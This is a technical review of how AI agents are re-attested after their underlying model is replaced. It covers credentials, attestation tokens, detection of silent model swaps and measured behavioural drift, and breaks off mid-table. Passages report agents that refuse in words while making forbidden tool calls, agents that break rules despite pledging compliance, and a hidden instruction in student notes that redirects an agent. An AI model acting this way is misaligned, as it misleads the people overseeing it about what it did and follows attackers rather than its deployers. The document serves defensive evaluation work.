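# Re-attestation of AI agents after a change of underlying model: full re-evaluation, partial re-evaluation or a new identity

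## What re-attestation means and why a model upgrade raises it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and connected tools carry them out. Before an organisation lets an agent touch real accounts, it would normally test the agent, grant it permissions and issue it credentials, which are signed tokens or certificates that prove to other systems who the agent is or what it may do. All of this happens while the agent runs on one particular model, but commercial models have short lives and are eventually replaced. Re-attestation means renewing or replacing, after such a change, the statements other people rely on about what is running and which tests it passed. It is not settled how much of the original approval the organisation then has to repeat.

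### The parts of an agent and the one that changes

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a triple, $A = (M, \Sigma, P)$. Here $M$ is the underlying model. $\Sigma$ is the external state, which the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent and answers for its permissions) keeps outside the model. It consists of a description of the agent's role, memories of past work and standing rules. $P$ is the interaction protocol, which covers the task specification and the prompt format. A model transition replaces only $M$, with $M'$, so the agent becomes $A' = (M', \Sigma, P)$.

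The triple fits their experiment, in which agents chose between options in written compliance scenarios. An agent working in a business also has tools and permissions, and both matter for approval. Tools are the functions it uses to read a database or send a payment, and permissions determine what it may do with them. A model upgrade normally changes neither.

A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-service agent on a model rented from a provider. The agent's external state holds the returns policy and notes on earlier conversations, and its tools reach the order database, the mail system and the payment system. Its permissions cover four action classes (groups of actions with similar consequences): reading customer records, sending messages, issuing refunds, and changing a payout account, the bank account into which the retailer pays money. To switch models, the retailer may need to edit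 only one line of configuration. From the next request on, a model that perhaps nobody has tried in this role has the old agent's memory, instructions and access to the payment system.

The upgrade changes only one part of the agent, but that part chooses the actions. Operators typically reload the same files onto the new model and assume that the agent will behave as before. When Kang and colleagues tested this assumption, it held for one pair of models and failed for two other pairs. Kang and colleagues also separate three claims that an operator might make: that the model performs well, that the external state improves its performance, and that the agent's behaviour survives the transition. The first two can be true while the third is false. The retailer can therefore learn something about the new model $M'$ from the provider's benchmark scores, but very little about whether its own agent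 will still handle refunds as it did in March.

### Identity, two kinds of attestation, and permission

Four things go together when an agent is approved, so people use one word for all of them, but a change of model separates them.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), a security design for agents that deal with other organisations, separates identity, which establishes which agent is making a request, from what is running behind that identity and what the agent may do. It does so because an agent whose model someone has swapped still passes every identity check, as its key and certificate are unchanged. In the retailer's case, the payment system would recognise the agent on Tuesday just as it had on Monday.

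Identity also has several levels. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identity of the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configured deployment with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running process on one machine) and the delegated grant (what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do on their behalf). Two companies that rent the same weights share a model-level identity but have different agents. A model swap changes the model-level identity, but whether it also changes the agent-level identity is disputed, since the instructions and tools remain.

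Many deployers have not yet reached this problem. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (passwords for software). An agent on a shared key has no credential of its own to renew or withdraw.

Attestation of what is running is a verifiable statement about the configuration. In Nguyen and Husain's design, a check compares the running model, the tools and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with the approved versions, and blocks the request if they differ. After a legitimate upgrade this check should fail, because the new model is not on record. Once the deployer puts the new model on record, the check passes again, whether or not anyone has tested the new configuration.

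An attestation of evaluations passed is different. It records that a specific agent, running on a specific model, passed specific tests on a specific date. That record remains true after the upgrade, but it describes an agent that no longer runs. The closest existing document for a model is the model card, in which a developer records training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues class it as a disclosure rather than a credential, since it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. A model card also describes the provider's model, not the retailer's agent.

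Finally, permission is what the agent may do. A payment system that checks only for a valid token with the right to issue refunds will keep honouring that token until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the model behind the agent has changed. The same paper points out that even a perfect check of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because identical weights can give different outputs on identical inputs.

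So a deployer can truthfully say it has "re-attested" an agent after only entering a new model name in a register. Someone in another organisation may well take this to mean that the agent passed the refund tests again.

### How the model comes to change

Sometimes the deployer chooses a new model because it is better or cheaper, and can then decide when to switch. The retailer can run the old and new agents side by side for as long as it likes, and stay with the old one if the results are disappointing.

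That freedom ends when the provider retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that on September 30, 2026 the company notified customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Customers thus had 61 days' notice, one more than the minimum the company promises for publicly released models. Requests to a retired model return an error, so the agent covered by the old approval could no longer run, and the approval could not simply continue.

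This was not unusual, as the same page lists eight Claude models with retirement dates in 2026. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the retirement date, and it acknowledges that retirement costs researchers access to models for comparative studies. Deployers have the same problem. To find out whether the new agent differs from the old one by more than the old one varied between runs, the retailer has to collect the old agent's results before the old model is retired.

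The provider can also change which model a fixed name points to. According to Google's *model versions*, a documentation page for its cloud customers, an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model and switches automatically when a new one appears. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a notice to developers, set March 6, 2026 as the day its "-latest" alias would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, three days before the company discontinued the older model. One developer complained in the replies that Google had announced the shutdown only on February 26, eleven days ahead, although preview models were due two weeks' notice.

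If a deployer requests a model by an alias, its agent can get a new model without the deployer doing anything. If the approval file also identifies the model by that alias, the file still looks correct after the change. Requesting a dated version by name prevents silent replacement but not retirement. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.5 under both its dated and undated names.

### A duty without a content

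The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities from an international meeting of scientists, companies and government bodies in May 2026. Its companion report on agentic risk management sets out ten principles for people who build and run agents. One of them, "Traceable Identity", explicitly includes re-attestation. This principle is meant to make it possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

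The companion report divides the work among four groups. Model developers should supply verifiable information on the underlying model's origin and capabilities. They should also signal "material changes to the model" that trigger re-attestation, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and capability upgrades. Deployers should manage the agent's credentials throughout their life, "including re-attestation when agents or their underlying models change". Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and cloud platforms supply the trusted environments those credentials belong to.

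The two triggers differ because developers have to signal only material changes, whereas deployers have to re-attest after any change of model. "Material" has no defined threshold, so a developer that considers an update minor could send no signal, and a deployer that uses an alias might learn of the change from its customers.

The larger gap is that the companion report does not specify which tests the deployer must run for re-attestation, how many, on which actions, or whether the agent keeps its permissions in the meantime. The retailer could satisfy the wording with anything from a fresh certificate that names the new model to a repeat of every test it has.

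Other passages come close to addressing re-attestation. Under "Traceable Identity", the companion report calls for clear policies on whether credentials expire, transfer or require re-authorisation. These are the right options, but the passage concerns agents that outlive the user session in which someone authorised them. "Validated Deployment" calls for clear criteria for release, update and retraction, and leaves deployers to set criteria that suit their context. "Runtime Assurance" covers how to distinguish an agent that is unchanged since validation from one that has drifted, but its practical advice deals mostly with corrupted memory and isolation between sessions. The closing list of open problems includes retiring agents and revoking their credentials, but not re-attesting an agent that stays in service. These gaps are not a great failing in a report that describes its findings as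 exploratory, but they leave a deployer with no instructions for re-attesting an agent in the 61 days available.

### Three possible answers

The missing instructions reflect a disagreement over whether a model swap only changes an existing agent or can create a new one. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, groups the release of a new model with the tightening of a gate (a control that can stop an agent's action or make it try again) as changes that a deployer keeps making to an agent in service. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) asks when, under European law, a system stops being the same system and counts as a new one. Its example is an emergency department that uses an AI system to help prioritize patients. The supplier retrained the core model overnight for about a month while the product stayed unchanged, and clinicians found that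 the system's explanations no longer helped them talk with patients' families.

Three answers are on the table for the retailer.

Full re-evaluation means that the deployer runs the whole approval test suite again on the agent with its new model.

In a scoped re-evaluation, the deployer reruns only the tests for chosen classes of action, usually the high-risk ones, where failure is damaging or hard to reverse.

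A new identity means that the agent on its new model receives a fresh identifier and fresh credentials, and inherits no permission automatically.

### The retailer's figures

Comparing these answers in money and in risk requires numbers, which are invented like the retailer itself. The retailer runs each of the 1,200 test scenarios in its approval suite five times, and each run costs $0.40. It repeats the runs because an agent may pass a scenario once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. This variation between repeated runs of the same agent is called replication variance, and a deployer who does not know it cannot tell an effect of the new model from noise.

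| Action class | Scenarios | Runs | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading records | 600 | 3,000 | $1,200 |
| Sending messages | 300 | 1,500 | $600 |
| Issuing refunds | 200 | 1,000 | $400 |
| Changing a payout account | 100 | 500 | $200 |
| Whole suite | 1,200 | 6,000 | $2,400 |

Half of the scenarios concern reading records and only one in twelve concerns payout accounts, although payout errors can do more damage. A clumsy message calls for an apology from the retailer, but a wrong payout account sends money to a stranger, who may not return it. The agent makes 20,000 payout-account changes a year, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 20 misdirected accounts.

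## How a credential is tied to a model and how a change is detected

When the retailer's agent asks the payment system to issue a refund, it sends a request and a token. An ordinary token does not identify the model that wrote the request. To tie a credential to a model, someone has to measure the agent's configuration, sign the measurement and give the payment system approved values to compare it with. A company that runs a model on its own machines can do all of this. The retailer rents its model, so it cannot measure the weights and has to rely on what the provider tells it or on statistical tests of the model's output.

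### From measurement to refusal

Measurement usually means hashing. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a digest of 256 bits, and a change to even one weight produces a different digest. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, hashes a small model in one go, with all its weight tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the model) in a fixed order. A large model gets one digest per layer, and a Merkle tree combines these by hashing them in pairs until a single digest remains:

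$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(W_i), \qquad \text{root} = \mathrm{MerkleRoot}(h_0, \ldots, h_N)$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight tensor of layer $i$. Altering any layer changes the root, so one short value stands for the whole model.

The system prompt and the tools also shape what an agent does. Nguyen and Husain hash the system prompt, but they check a tool against the approved one by its module and function name. Comparing names is weaker than comparing hashes, because someone could presumably rewrite the function and keep its name. A full check would also cover the program files, the container they run in and the host machine, which their simulation leaves out.

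An agent's own report of its measurements is weak evidence, so Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, arranges the measurements in layers. The hardware measures a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that protects the code inside it from the rest of the machine. The TEE then measures the agent's model files and policies. The platform's owner signs the layer for the TEE, the deployer signs the one for the agent, and the model's provider signs the one for the model. The token includes a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old token as new. The profile has fields for the model's identifier, its digest, its input policy and the interfaces the agent may call. It has no fields for prompts or tools, which Messous mentions as possible additions, and none for test results.

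The party that checks the token needs reference values, which are measurements of the approved configuration. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the organisation that runs the agent writes the approved model, tool list and prompt digest into the agent's identity token. Every request also carries a signed report of what is running at that moment. The receiving organisation compares the report with the token and, if they differ, refuses the request before the model runs. However, the organisation that runs the agent supplies both the token values and the report, so the payment system must trust the retailer that they are accurate.

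Other designs handle a mismatch differently. Messous requires the checking party to reject the whole token if one component fails, unless that party's policy tolerates the failure of a minor component. In confidential computing, which runs software inside TEEs, a key service can withhold the decryption key so that an unapproved configuration cannot load the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists what operators of such systems must do after each kind of legitimate change. For a new model file, they must register its metadata, update the key policy and retire the old keys. The list does not require anyone to test how the new model behaves.

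Nguyen and Husain tested their check in a simulated federation of organisations, each with agents for offices such as admissions and the student registry. In one attack, someone silently ran the registrar's agent on a different model. They ran 75 trials, covering five wordings and five approved models with three repeats of each combination. The system refused the request in every trial with the check and in none without it. The replacement model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the registrar's work, so its answers did not reveal the swap. When the attack altered the system prompt instead, the check raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100%. All the security checks on one request took about 174 microseconds, or about three and a half seconds a year for the retailer's 20,000 payout-account changes.

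These results come from a simulation that ran in a single process, not from the software package that Nguyen and Husain released. In the package, the host machine reports what is running. The check therefore detects an unauthorised edit on an uncompromised machine, but an attacker who controls the machine can report the approved values and run something else. Signatures from secure hardware would make that much harder, but the prototype doesn't use them.

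### Evidence that goes stale

In the simulation, the check runs once, when a request first enters the federation. A real agent may keep a connection open for hours, and its deployer can change the model during that time. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) therefore requires that the other side must be able to obtain fresh evidence about the platform and the agent's current state, such as its model, tools and policies, before a high-impact operation. A cryptographic link to the open connection prevents anyone from replaying the evidence elsewhere. The exchange should also work without setting up the connection again.

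In the retailer's case, the payment system could accept the morning's evidence when the agent reads a record, but require new evidence before each change of payout account. Jiang and Wang do not define "high-impact", so the owner of the payment system would have to decide which actions qualify.

All three documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months. Jiang and Wang's version expired on May 17, 2026, Messous's on August 27 and Sharif's on October 2. The drafts build on published work. In April 2025 the IETF issued RFC 9711, a general format for attestation tokens, but it has no fields specific to AI models, which Messous wants to add. A payment company that wanted to require such evidence today would have to agree on the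 details with each customer.

### A test score inside a credential

The designs described so far attest to what is running. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts an evaluation result into a credential. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, which its controller registers on a blockchain and manages with cryptographic keys. Issuers then sign credentials about that identifier. Before signing, an issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the claimed model. The issuer also tests the agent's tools and runs a benchmark.

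Their sample credential records an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on the AgentBench benchmark, along with the benchmark's version, a link to the full report and four partial scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four, which range from 0.68 for operating-system tasks to 0.89 for lateral thinking. The credential attaches the score to the agent's identifier and does not name the model.

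If the retailer's agent held this credential and the retailer then changed the model, the identifier and the keys would stay the same. Another agent checking the credential would verify the signatures, the nonce, the issuer, the subject and the expiry date, and find them all valid. Xu and colleagues add two live checks, but any competent new model would pass both. In one, the agent has to summarise a text, fetch the date and compute a hash, to show that it is working. The other compares digests of the conversation so far, to show that the agent has not lost its context. Xu and colleagues treat the underlying model as a static attribute that the issuer establishes at the start, so no later step checks it. The score would stay in use until the credential expired, although nobody had run the benchmark on the new model.

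A simple repair would be to put the model's digest in the same credential as the score and reject the credential when a different model is running. Secure hardware could tie the score to the model. The IETF draft *AIR v1* (July 2026) describes a signed receipt that software inside a TEE issues after each request. The receipt binds the model's identity to digests of the input and output. The draft concerns single requests, but a tester could collect receipts for a whole evaluation. If the retailer ran its 500 payout-account runs this way, the receipts would show that a particular model gave particular answers to particular inputs, and an outsider with the transcripts could recompute the score. The receipts would not show whether the payment tools carried out the model's calls. The provider would also have to run the model inside a TEE, which a customer of the retailer's size can hardly insist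 on.

### A model behind an API

The retailer sends text to the provider's programming interface (API) and receives text back, while the weights stay with the provider. For this case, Messous recommends that the token include a model identifier, which the checking party can match against an endorsement from the provider. The evidence then consists only of the identifier and the provider's endorsement.

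The same limit applies to the perfect result against swapped models. Nguyen and Husain's agents ran on models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights outsiders cannot hash, so for those models the check can only have compared names. It would catch someone who edited the retailer's configuration to request another model, but it would miss a change in what the provider serves under the same name.

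Anthony Ray Coslett of Fall Risk AI, a company with patents pending in this field, describes this gap in a technical note, *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*. He argues that ordinary deployment systems authenticate files, credentials and agents but do not verify which neural network is computing the answer. His companion note, *Measured Model Substitution Under Valid Agent Credentials*, reports three model swaps on a live endpoint during which the tokens and API keys remained valid.

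Sharif proposes that the provider sign every output. The signature would cover digests of the output, the model's weights and, optionally, the request. The customer would fetch the provider's public key, verify the signature, and check that the timestamp is no more than about 300 seconds off and that the nonce is new. The customer could then compare the weight digest with known versions. Only this last step would reveal new weights under an old name, but the draft makes it optional. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its outputs this way.

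### What a test result refers to

Suppose the retailer's approval file records that the agent passed its payout tests on model X. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split such a claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration passed the tests. The second is that anyone who requests model X later reaches that same configuration. They call the second property referential stability, and define it as

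$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $i$ is the name, $c$ is an occasion on which someone uses it (at some date, in some region, from some account), and $s$ is the configuration that answers. The configuration includes the weights and also the provider's own prompts, safety filters and serving software. $C$ is the full range of occasions on which people want to rely on the finding. If the equation holds across $C$, the claim is "bound". If it does not, the claim is "unbound", which means that it may well be true of the configuration someone tested, but nobody can establish later which configuration that was.

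Conventional software mostly avoids this problem. A vulnerability report lists the affected versions and a firmware audit cites a digest, so later readers can check whether the report covers their software. A hosted model's name only directs a request to a service, and even routine maintenance can change the model behind it. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a researcher who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether the results still applied. Providers may also serve different configurations to different customers or regions during a gradual release, so the retailer's test account and its live agent could reach different systems on the same day.

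A re-attestation rule such as "repeat the tests when the model changes" works only if the deployer can tell when the model has changed. A deployer who cannot tell must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out for auditors.

A dated model name is the usual protection, because providers document dated versions as fixed, but not aliases. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how far one can verify this with `system_fingerprint`, a value OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration behind it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 values under six model names, keeping the prompt, settings, account and network address the same.

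| Name requested | Kind | Distinct values | Share of the most common |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest dated name returned 37 different values in two months. The figures support Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, but they are not evidence that the dated models kept changing in a way a customer would notice. OpenAI has not published exactly what the value depends on, and a different server or software version might change it while the weights stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and a count of values cannot establish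 that.

The gpt-4o alias shared 121 values with the dated version of August 2024, 94% of that version's total, and none with the other two dated versions. A deployer who logged the values could probably have noticed the alias moving to another version, because the familiar values would have disappeared. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API. A dated name is still the better entry for the retailer's approval file, but the retailer has to trust the provider to keep everything that matters unchanged under that name.

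Ristea and Mavroudis see two better options. A provider can run its models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attest to the configuration, which would expose even a deliberately concealed update if the provider had set the system up honestly. That would take hardware, engineering and key management that do not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale. Alternatively, an outsider can probe the model repeatedly and compare its answers over time without the provider's cooperation, though this can show only that a change is likely.

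### Detecting a swap from the outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the comparison into a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the API, and asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The retailer's trusted source would be the answers it saved on the day of approval. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

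$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted source $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the API's distribution $Q$, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. For $k$, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long, and two answers agree at 40 positions on average when they come from the same set but at 30 when they come from different sets. The result is 40 + 40 − 2 × 30 = 20, whereas two sets from the same model should give a result near zero. To judge whether 20 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets give a value at least that large.

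The method needs only samples, so it can be used on any API, but it can miss real changes. Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models after quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save money. The test's power, the probability that it flags a real change, stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is about how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model. The test initially did better on larger models, so Cai and colleagues used those to study a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests.

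Partial substitution is hard to detect because, if the provider diverts a share $q$ of requests, the API's distribution becomes $(1-q)P + qQ$ and the squared discrepancy is only $q^2$ times what it would be under full substitution. If the provider diverts one request in ten, the squared discrepancy is a hundredth as large, so the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many samples.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Cai and colleagues found large discrepancies between instances of the same model, even at a reputable hosting company, and attribute them to differences in the software that serves the model. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. If the retailer tested every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. To expect only one a year, it would have to lower the rate to about 0.01%, and would then miss more real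 changes.

A later test yields more information from each paid request but requires a copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the API with a reference model that the tester runs locally. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, the tester draws one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the API's answer by the probabilities that the local copy assigns. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. This works for models with published weights, but the retailer rents a closed model and has no local copy.

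Recent work has made continuous monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses log probabilities, the numbers some APIs return to show how likely each possible token was. These can shift even when the visible text stays the same, so a check only needs to request a single token. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin. A single run of the retailer's full approval suite costs $2,400.

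The same paper reports on 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers, sampled hourly for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints (about 15%). All but three of the changes affected models with open weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. Nobody outside the providers could confirm the changes, so they remain suspected. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

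For APIs that return no log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts at which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the weights can then noticeably alter how often each token appears. The tester repeats these prompts and checks whether those frequencies have changed. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best one that uses only visible output. If that ratio applied to the $146 above, the retailer could check its model every hour for about $5 a year.

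A reseller of model access can also advertise an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits such "shadow APIs" for deceptive claims about the model. *KBF* (2026) offers buyers a test built on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The tester asks the official API a set of candidate questions, keeps those it answers consistently, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently, and then asks the reseller the same questions. This shows whether the reseller matches the official service today. To check whether the official service still matches the one it approved in March, the retailer would need saved answers from that time.

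A full upgrade to another model should be easier to detect than an unannounced adjustment to the same one. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight questions. They note that such methods average out variation within one model, so they may miss a configuration change behind a fixed name. A provider that wanted to hide an update could also recognise the test questions and tune the new model to answer them as the old one did. To counter this, they propose publishing some questions, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a changing set private. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the tester has reason to suspect that the provider has adapted to the test.

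The retailer can run an hourly test at little cost and re-evaluate the agent if the test detects a change. The test does not show whether the change affects refunds, because its prompts are chosen for their sensitivity to small changes and have nothing to do with refunds.

### An approved build can still misbehave

A matching digest shows that the approved build is running but not that it behaves well, as Nguyen and Husain's results illustrate. In one of their attacks, a student's advising notes contain a hidden instruction that tells the agent to output text chosen by the attacker. The system stopped 52% of these attacks with all its blocking checks switched on and 51% with none. The model, tools and system prompt were all the approved ones, so the attestation check had no mismatch to detect. Results depended mostly on the choice of model. Two of the five models stopped none of the attacks,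 and another stopped 93%. If the retailer moved from the most resistant of these models to one of the weakest and updated its register, the check would pass before and after the upgrade, even though the agent had lost nearly all its resistance to such an instruction in a customer's message.

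## How far an agent's behaviour changes when its model is replaced

Finding out whether the retailer's agent treats refund requests differently on a new model requires giving it the same tasks before and after the swap and comparing what it does. Most such measurements on agents date from 2026. The size of the change depends heavily on which two models are compared and what the test measures.

### One agent on three models

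Kang and colleagues gave the same external state to three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The state consisted of a persona (a compliance-minded office assistant with four working principles) and a memory of three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners. They took one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains in PACT, a benchmark of how well workplace assistants follow rules under pressure. For each scenario, they varied the pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule did not apply) and whether the prompt explicitly told the agent to comply, which made 96 items.

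Each run had three turns. The agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose one of several options in the scenario, and decided again after someone challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and compared the choices with a list of compliant options.

To measure replication variance, the team ran every agent a second time in a fresh session. They also ran each model without the persona and memory, and once more with a note explaining that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values had not. With five runs per item, three models and four conditions, the team completed 5,760 runs. The table shows compliance after the challenge, with 95% intervals in brackets and differences in percentage points.

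| Model | Compliance | Difference between two sessions | Effect of persona and memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 97.1% (95.0 to 98.9) | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.8) | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% (91.7 to 96.9) | +0.2 (−2.9 to 3.1) | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM | 93.8% (91.1 to 96.1) | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.3) | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

Kang and colleagues count a model swap as drift if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is larger than that between two sessions of the same agent. Swaps between Gemma and GLM (a difference of 3.3 points, 0.7 to 6.2) and between Gemma and DeepSeek (2.5 points, 0.1 to 5.3) meet both conditions. A swap between GLM and DeepSeek does not count as drift, because the interval for its 0.7-point difference includes zero (−1.8 to 3.5).

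The evidence for drift between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak. The interval for this pair starts at 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues also did not correct for making several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. A standard correction for three comparisons would widen each interval by about a fifth. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek would then include zero, while the one for Gemma and GLM would stay just above it.

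The apparent match between GLM and DeepSeek is no more certain. The interval for their difference reaches 3.5 points, so the gap could be as large as the one between Gemma and GLM. The result also depends on how unclear answers are treated. In 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, the judge could not tell what the agent had finally chosen, and Kang and colleagues left these runs out of the rates. Counting them as failures would have put GLM at about 90% or 91%, roughly three points behind DeepSeek. Although an unclear answer is not a violation, the retailer's payment system could not act on one.

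All three swaps were between models from different developers, whereas a move from one Claude Sonnet to the next stays within a family. The 96 multiple-choice items are variations on only 12 scenarios. An agent with real tools can go wrong in ways the answer options don't include, so the multiple-choice format may understate the change, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

Drift of this size would have a small but not negligible effect on the retailer. Suppose a caller argues with the agent about a security rule in 1% of payout-account changes, or 200 a year. If compliance in these cases fell by 3.3 percentage points, there would be about seven more violations a year.

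The last column of the table matters for choosing a replacement, because a retailer that compared candidate models without its own instructions could pick the wrong one. Gemma complied in 91.2% of runs without the persona and memory, less often than GLM did with them, but Gemma was the most compliant of the three models when it had them. The note about changed infrastructure made no significant difference to any model.

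### Promises and tool calls

The agents' stated commitments did not help detect drift. The judge rated them 4 or 5 in every run under every condition, and the three models averaged between 4.90 and 4.98. Yet with their persona and memory in place, the agents broke the rule after the challenge in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. An operator who only asked the new agent whether it would follow company policy would have approved all three models. A more specific question, such as what the policy says about a given case, might distinguish the models better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

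An agent can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, though a refusal in a live conversation is still better evidence than a promise. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in six regulated fields, including finance, employment and pharmaceuticals. Each agent had four or five simulated tools, and users tried to obtain sensitive data or actions that the rules forbade. A program checked every tool call against the rules and separately checked the agent's final message for a refusal. The experiment gave 17,420 usable results and cost about $120 in API fees.

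All six models sometimes refused a request in text while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt included a safety paragraph. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use, where it made a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79%). With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of its refusals.

The wording of the system prompt changed the results a great deal, and by different amounts for different models. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden tool call.

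| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety paragraph added | Encouragement to use tools added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The same safety paragraph added 15 points for Claude and 42 for GPT-5.2. Encouragement to use tools lowered the share for five models but more than doubled it for DeepSeek, which called fewer tools in response, for unknown reasons. If the retailer has spent months refining its system prompt on the old model, it cannot assume that the prompt will restrain the new one as much.

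These percentages overstate how much the models differ in judgement. Claude called no tool in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The figures come from attempts to misuse the agent, so they don't measure how often it fails with ordinary customers. Cartagena and Teixeira judged only the last message, and some agents may have made the forbidden call before refusing.

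An agent might change a payout account and then tell the caller that it cannot do so. The refusal would not undo the change, but a test that checks only the conversation would pass this run. The retailer therefore has to check the log of tool calls as well.

### Memory written by the old model

In the compliance experiment, the researchers wrote one memory and gave it to every model. A working agent's memory is usually its own model's summary of past conversations, which leaves things out. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when another model inherits such a memory.

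Goyal and Ray compared four memory formats: the complete transcript, transcript passages retrieved by a search system, free-form notes written by a model, and records in a fixed schema, where a model fills in set fields such as a project's deadline. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, took turns writing and reading the memory.

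The transcript formats do not depend on a model's summary, so the swap mattered mainly for the other two. The table shows what an operator would see when switching from Llama to Qwen while keeping the old memory.

| Format | Llama with its own memory | Qwen with Llama's memory | Qwen with its own memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
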